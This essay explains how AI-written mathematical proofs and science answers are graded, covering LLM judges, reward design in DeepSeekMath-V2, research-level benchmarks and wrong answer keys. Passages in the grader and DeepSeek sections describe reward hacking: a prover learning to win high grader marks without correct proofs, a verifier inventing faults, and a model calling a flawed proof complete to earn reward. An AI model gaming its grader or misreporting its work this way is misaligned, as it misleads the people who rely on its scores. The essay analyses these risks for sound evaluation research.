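The better marks were still useful for choosing between proofs. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs. When o3 judged each one only as right or wrong, the proofs it chose averaged 2.48 out of 7. The full ProofGrader method, which takes the median of five marks, chose proofs that averaged 4.14. Choosing the best proof every time would have given an average of 4.62.

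### Good rankings from unreliable marks

Google DeepMind's IMO-GradingBench, described in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), tests judges that have neither aid. Models sort 1,000 expert-marked solutions to olympiad-level problems into four grades: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. The grades were about equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%.

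Comparing final answers with a key was again much easier: Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 791 of 800 solutions (98.9%).

With a reference solution and marking guidelines, the same model looks much more reliable. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of problems. But each average covers 30 proofs, so mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Correlation also ignores leniency, since a judge that added a point to every expert mark would still have a correlation of 1. For 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

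Luong and colleagues found that the grader sometimes missed high-level errors in logic and sometimes marked down correct but unconventional proofs. They recommend using it alongside human graders when individual marks matter. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which used this grader to test a system for writing proofs, also had people mark some of the proofs. It suggests treating disagreement between the grader and the human markers as a possible sign that the system has learned to get high marks from the grader without writing correct proofs.

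### Training a grader, and a grader for the grader

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek-AI tried to train a model, the verifier, to judge proofs without a reference solution. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, they had experts score model-written proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. They then trained the verifier to list a proof's faults and score it. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

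A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 receives this reward in full even if it invents the fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented explanation receives little reward. The average quality of the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier measured this itself, and the verifier was being trained to raise the meta-verifier's ratings. The accuracy of the verifier's scores didn't change.

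Next, they trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. Its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

If the verifier gives a proof 0, the model earns up to 0.24 for accurately describing the proof's faults and nothing for calling it complete. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. This rewards candour, but only as judged against the verifier's score, so the model can still earn 1 by calling a flawed proof complete if the verifier passes it.

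A similar problem affects the data used to train later verifiers. In the last two rounds, a program replaced the human markers. It ran many checks on each proof and gave it full marks if no check found a fault that the meta-verifier confirmed. A proof whose flaw every check missed would therefore enter the training data as an example of a correct proof. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

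The finished system keeps revising its proofs until one passes 64 checks in a row or it runs out of attempts. Repeated checks are good at catching flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each check has an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, more checks won't help. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses a similar rule in a later system and, for its experiments, has three models from other companies mark the chosen proofs. These models are less likely to miss the same kinds of flaws as the verifier, though they may still miss some of them.

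Human markers confirmed that DeepSeek's method can work. They found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. But the verifier can still accept a faulty proof, because it doesn't check each step formally as a kernel does.

### How experts marked First Proof

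Research problems seldom come with a marking scheme. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the June 2026 round, in which four systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 solutions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals and recruited 30 specialists. Two or three of them refereed each solution, much as they would for a journal, and an editorial board then gave it one of four verdicts:

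- essentially flawless
- requires minor revisions
- requires major revisions
- rejected

The first two grades were passes. A proof with a gap needed only minor revisions if the referees were so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it that they wouldn't need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof couldn't fall below that grade, however badly written, and good writing couldn't make up for a broken argument.

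At least one system produced a passing solution to seven of the ten problems. Referees often found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A judge that rewards detail could easily overrate such solutions. On three problems, some systems found proofs unlike the contributors' own, so a grader that only looked for the reference solution's steps might have failed them.

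Experts can also be uncertain about a verdict or disagree with each other. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best system's score as "six or seven" because some solutions were borderline. In *IMProofBench* (2025), another test with research problems, human graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic.

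The third round, in October 2026, scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a wrong proof could get a negative score, while a blank or an admitted partial result got 0. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only if the proof is more than 50% likely to be right. With a pass mark of 0.5, a system called ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven.

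### What a judge can do once the proof is correct

It is safer to use an LLM judge when a kernel has already checked that the proof is correct. Mathlib's reviewers often send back proofs that compile, for instance because they are hard to follow or repeat something already in the library. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) tested whether models could predict these decisions. The models scored proofs on use of the library, use of automation, clarity of structure, quality of the statement and adherence to Mathlib's conventions, and could search the library before deciding.

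For each of 218 results from Mathlib, the test paired an early version that reviewers had sent back with a later one that they accepted. A judge scored the versions separately and got the pair right if it gave the accepted one a higher score. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 80.8% of pairs and the weakest of the six judges on 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 had picked out the pairs with significant differences, which may have given it an advantage.

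In one case, the early version took several lines to prove something already in Mathlib, and the accepted version did it in one line. Every judge marked the early version down, which an ordinary style checker couldn't have done.

However, running a judge again reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. That makes the judges too unreliable to decide alone what goes into the library, but a mistaken verdict here can only waste a reviewer's time or let in a clumsy proof, not a false theorem.

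### Is a proof that nobody understands enough?

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, teaching and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton make the same case against OpenAI's release in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They argue that "correctness is not comprehension", since people can learn from a verified but unreadable proof that a theorem is true, but not why, and they gain no technique to use elsewhere. They even say that such a proof doesn't function as a proof.

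They also doubt that machine checking settles correctness. One reason is that definitions can be wrong. Euler's formula gives 2 for a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces, but the total is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which shapes the formula covers. The other reason is that the checker is software. In 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and an independent checker called Nanoda did not catch it.

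Both objections are serious, but people can address them with more checking. For the Riemann hypothesis, the definitions were public and vetted before the proof arrived. Two of the checkers that accepted the proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. Readers still have to trust set theory and the computers, but this takes far less trust than relying on a referee to follow every line. The objections are stronger against the papers in OpenAI's release whose statements nobody has compared with the Lean code.

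The complaint about understanding is different because no amount of checking would answer it. Fukui accepts that a kernel provides no understanding, but points out that this doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. He calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt". Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding his own proof. Within five days of the proof's release, a rewrite had cut it to about 113,000 lines, and mathematicians had proposed a joint project to produce a readable version.

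## Do the same lessons hold in physics, chemistry and biology?

Most science questions in AI benchmarks have a number, a formula or a short phrase as their answer, so a grader can compare responses with a key, as in mathematics. LLM judges miss errors in scientific derivations much as they do in mathematical ones. Answer checking differs more between the two fields, because in science two correct answers may differ slightly and the key may be wrong or open to dispute.

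### What counts as the same answer?

A physical quantity has a unit, so 5 metres matches 500 centimetres but not 500 metres. It may also depend on measured constants. If one student takes the acceleration due to gravity as 9.81 m/s² and another as 10, their answers can differ by about 2% without either being wrong. The checker therefore needs a tolerance wide enough to accept such differences but narrow enough to reject mistakes. With a tolerance of 3%, it will catch a missing factor of two but not a missing 1% correction for air resistance, which may be what the question tests.

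A question may also call for an approximation. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about a small body near two heavy ones that orbit each other. The task is to find one of the points where the small body can stay still relative to the other two. The answer key puts the point at −R(1 + 5α/12), where R is the distance between the heavy bodies and α is the second one's share of their total mass. A more exact calculation would give a slightly different answer, so the question includes an instruction to keep only the terms in α⁰ and α¹.

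In chemistry, the answer may be a molecule, which can be written correctly in many ways. The key to another problem in the same benchmark lists furan-2-carbaldehyde in three notations. One is the SMILES string O=Cc1ccco1, which represents the molecule as a line of text. The string c1cc(oc1)C=O describes the same molecule, and so does its everyday name, furfural. A program can convert different SMILES strings to one standard form before comparing them, but it can't do that for a phrase. The key to a biology problem is "RNA polymerase elongation rate", and a grader needs some biology to see that "how fast the enzyme copies the gene" means the same thing.

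Some questions have several defensible answers because they don't say which convention to use. Yeadon and colleagues dropped one such question, about fatigue, the weakening of a material under repeated loading. The answer key used a maximum of 10⁷ load cycles, but 10⁶ is equally standard and gives a different answer.

### A missing half

Suppose a ball of mass m falls from a height h onto the top of a vertical spring of stiffness k. What distance x does it compress the spring before it stops? Here is a derivation that reads well.

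The ball falls a total distance of h + x, so it loses potential energy mg(h + x), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At the lowest point the ball is at rest, so all of this energy is in the spring, and mg(h + x) = kx². Solving the quadratic equation gives

x = (mg/2k) · (1 + √(1 + 4kh/mg)).

But the energy in a spring is ½kx², not kx². With the half restored, the answer is

x = (mg/k) · (1 + √(1 + 2kh/mg)).

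Each step after the missing half follows correctly from the one before, so a judge that checks only for this will find little wrong. Checking the units doesn't reveal the error, because a factor of two has no units. Some limiting cases don't reveal it either. As the spring gets stiffer, the compression correctly shrinks to zero in both formulas.

The case h = 0, where the ball is held just touching the spring and then released, does expose the error. The wrong formula gives x = mg/k, where the spring pushes up as hard as gravity pulls down. But a ball at its lowest point is about to move upwards, so the spring must be pushing harder than that. The right formula gives x = 2mg/k.

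Putting in numbers works too. If m = 1 kg, g = 10 m/s², k = 100 N/m and h = 0.4 m, the right formula gives 0.40 m and the wrong one 0.26 m. At 0.26 m, the ball has lost 6.6 joules of potential energy but the spring holds only 3.3, so the ball must still be moving.

These checks don't need a key, but a formula can pass them and still be wrong, as the stiff spring shows. With a key, a program only has to compare 0.26 with 0.40. Checking only for answers that are off by a factor of two would miss this error, because the right answer is between √2 and 2 times the wrong one, depending on h.

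### Formulas and guesses

*PHYBench* (2025) contains 500 original physics problems whose answers are formulas. It reports accuracy alongside a score based on edit distance, which is how much one formula has to change to become another. This score distinguishes near-misses from wild guesses, but it measures how much the expressions differ, not how serious the physical mistake is. For example, a ball that falls onto a spring from a great height compresses it by about √(2mgh/k). Leaving out the 2 is a small edit, but it makes the answer 29% too small. Changing a plus to a minus is also a small edit, and it can reverse the direction of a force.

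*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test. More than 50 physicists wrote 71 unpublished challenges, each comparable to an entry-level research project, and divided them into 190 smaller tasks. Each problem specifies the symbols, conventions and units to use. A script compares the model's answer with the key, using a tolerance that physicists set. If a formula is too complicated for algebra software, the model writes a Python function instead, and the script runs it on test cases. Such test cases would easily distinguish the two spring formulas, which give different results whenever the inputs are positive.

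Physics results often come out as 0, 1/2 or π, which a model could guess. Zhu and colleagues therefore asked for less predictable quantities, such as numbers with several decimal places. They rarely needed yes-or-no questions, but when they did, they asked several related ones and required every answer to be right. Random guesses on five such questions would all be right about 3% of the time.

When the benchmark came out in September 2025, the best score without tools was 5.7%, by GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.2 now has 35.7% on the original challenges, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. The physicists have since released a revised set.

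GPQA is a science test written by experts with doctorates. Its multiple-choice format makes answers easier to grade but also easier to guess. GPT-4 scored 39% on the test in 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, GPT-4 knew about 19% of the answers and GPT-5.2 about 89%.

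Without the answer options, random guessing would score close to zero, and a model could no longer work backwards from the options. But the grader would have to compare free-form answers, and someone would have to rewrite questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of these compounds is the most acidic?"

### Marks for each step

Physics olympiads give marks for steps as well as answers, so their official marking schemes can be used to grade a model's working. *HiPhO* (2025) draws on 13 recent olympiad exams. It scores steps for the seven exams that have official marking schemes, but only four exams support more than one solution.

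As with proofs, a correct solution by an unexpected method may lose marks. In the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, one marking scheme gave 0.1 points for finding how a quantity, v_c(r), behaves when r is very large, and another 0.1 for when r is very small. A correct solution by another method may not need those limits, so a grader who followed the scheme strictly could deduct both marks. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that solved some parts of the exam by very different methods from the official ones.

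The people who marked the agent's solutions had to decide how much working was enough. The researchers told the agent to give as much detail as possible, but it still skipped some steps. The markers didn't deduct anything for minor gaps that an expert could easily fill, a rule the researchers describe as a bit subjective. An automatic grader would need a rule for this too, and the studies of mathematical proofs suggest that judges often disagree with experts about which gaps matter.

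### One benchmark with both kinds of grading

FrontierScience, the OpenAI benchmark with the orbit problem, has one part graded by answer and another by rubric. Wang and colleagues published 160 of its more than 700 questions. Olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote the 100 olympiad questions. Researchers wrote the other 60, each meant to take a specialist at least three to five hours.

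GPT-5 grades both parts. For an olympiad question, it checks whether the model's answer is equivalent to the answer key. For a research question, it scores the response against a 10-point rubric, and at least 7 points counts as a success.

The rubrics cover intermediate results as well as the conclusion. Many items in the sample physics rubric are equations, so marking them is like checking a series of small answers. The sample chemistry rubric requires more judgement because it gives a full point for a correct explanation with the right detail and half a point for a vaguer one.

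The physics rubric also seems to contradict itself. Its task concerns waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and two of its one-point items cover the wave's frequency at low temperature. Let w be the square of the plasma's natural frequency, in suitable units. At zero temperature, the square of the wave's frequency is 1 + w under one item and

½ · [5 + w ± √(9 − 6w + 4w²)]

under the other. If w = 1, the first gives 2, but the second gives 1.68 or 4.32. Replacing 4w² with w² makes the items agree, so the 4 is probably a mistake. A judge that followed this rubric literally would take a point off a correct solution.

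Wang and colleagues report that, with the rubric, the model's judgements "did not meaningfully differ" from people's. They acknowledge that marking by rubric is less objective than comparing answers and depends on how capable the judge is. As with the university proofs, a slightly generous mark can turn a fail into a pass.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports much lower launch scores on the research part.

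| Model | Olympiad part (graded by answer) | Research part (graded by rubric) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% |

The difference between the columns doesn't show how much stricter a rubric is, because the research questions are also much harder. The scores may understate how well OpenAI's models compare with others, since the question writers discarded some tasks that OpenAI's internal models solved. All four models are at least about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

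### The same solutions under different graders

A fairer comparison would grade the same solutions by checking the answer, by applying a rubric, and by using a judge that has no answer key. Two physics studies come close, but neither applied a rubric to problems with known answers.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to school and textbook questions. Three people had marked the same answers. Each model marked every answer once without a solution, once with the correct solution and once with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign or doubling the main number. The table gives each judge's average error as a share of the marks available.

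| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |

By the same measure, an individual person differed from the majority verdict by 5.1%.

Giving the models the correct solution seems to have helped mainly with answers that deserved to lose marks. On the 652 answers that people gave full marks, the average of the five models' marks was off by 7.9% without the solution and 8.4% with it. Over all 1,151 answers, the error fell from 12.7% to 8.3%, so on the other 499 it must have fallen from about 19% to about 8%. Part of that drop may come from the prompt, because the version with the solution also told the models to be strict.

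When given a false solution, the judges often gave a correct answer almost no marks. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges defer to the solution instead of checking the physics. But the prompt told the judges to mark by comparison with the solution, so they were largely following instructions.

The earlier study of physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) lets us directly compare an answer check with judges that had no answer key. Of its 237 solutions, 83 had wrong answers, 24 had right answers but a false step, and 130 had neither fault. An answer check fails the 83 and passes the rest. The table compares this check with four of the eight judges that Yeadon and colleagues tested without the key, showing how well each separates the 107 flawed solutions from the other 130.

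| Grader | Flawed solutions caught | Flawless solutions passed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 78% | 100% | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 79.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 97% | 8% | 52.5% |

Comparing the answers therefore identified flawed solutions better than any of the eight models did by reading the reasoning without a key. DeepSeek-V4 Flash caught more flawed solutions than any other model, but only because it objected to nearly every solution.

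Most of the false steps in the 24 solutions with right answers did little harm. In eight solutions, the mistake was in an attempt that the model abandoned or later repaired. In seven it concerned a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip in calculation that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. One of these answered a question about whether a resonance frequency of a violin moves up or down when a mute is put on its bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, which doesn't show that the frequency does. The answer was right because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency. Two cases out of 237 are too few to estimate how often physics solutions reach the right answer without a valid argument.

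### When the key is wrong

The answer check had an advantage in that comparison because the researchers had corrected the answer key first. Of the 99 HLE physics questions they examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible.

Official answers may be less reliable in chemistry and biology. In July 2025, the research company FutureHouse audited HLE's 321 text-only questions in those subjects, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. One disputed answer is that oganesson was the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, but scientists have made only five atoms of it, and theory predicts that it would be a solid.

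Scale AI, which created HLE with the Center for AI Safety, then ran its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Its experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. That figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, so part of the gap between the two audits comes from how they define a wrong answer key.

The way HLE's creators chose questions probably increased the share of wrong keys. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, people submitted more than 70,000 questions, and only the 13,000 or so that stumped several leading models went to human review. A question with a wrong key nearly always passes this test, because a model that knows the right answer will disagree with the key. If 5% of the submissions, or 3,500, had wrong keys and all passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000. Reviewers could have removed them, but they didn't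 have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reviewed all 2,500 questions. They kept 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affect only the worked solution, so not every corrected question had a wrong answer key. In one physics question, the original solution gave a negative value for an energy that must be positive, an error that checking the sign would have caught.

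GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% on the original questions to 43.3% on the corrected set, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 40.4% to 48.2%. On just the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Correcting the faulty questions raised the scores of all seven models in the results table by between 8 and 12 points and left their order unchanged, apart from one broken tie. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as one source of evidence about which answer keys were wrong, though experts made the final decisions.

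The Center for AI Safety continues to correct HLE through HLE-Rolling, a version that incorporates feedback from outside experts and replaces some easy questions with harder ones. It was last updated on 17 September 2026. Artificial Analysis also reports results on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Such sets become more important as models improve, because a model that answers every question correctly will score only 82% if 18% of the test's keys are wrong.

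A wrong answer key also misleads a judge that reads the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven judges physics solutions with wrong answers, but told them that each solution's answer was correct. The share of solutions in which the judges flagged errors was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no key. Claude Fable 5 flagged errors in 83% of solutions without a key, but in only 19% with the wrong one.

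In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact faulty step without an answer key. When given a wrong key, it passed the solution in 98 of those cases. Judges also flagged more flawless solutions when a false key contradicted them. The share they flagged was 58 percentage points higher than with the true key, and in 83% of the additional cases they blamed a step in the middle of the derivation. Developers can avoid these errors by having the judge assess the reasoning before it sees the key.
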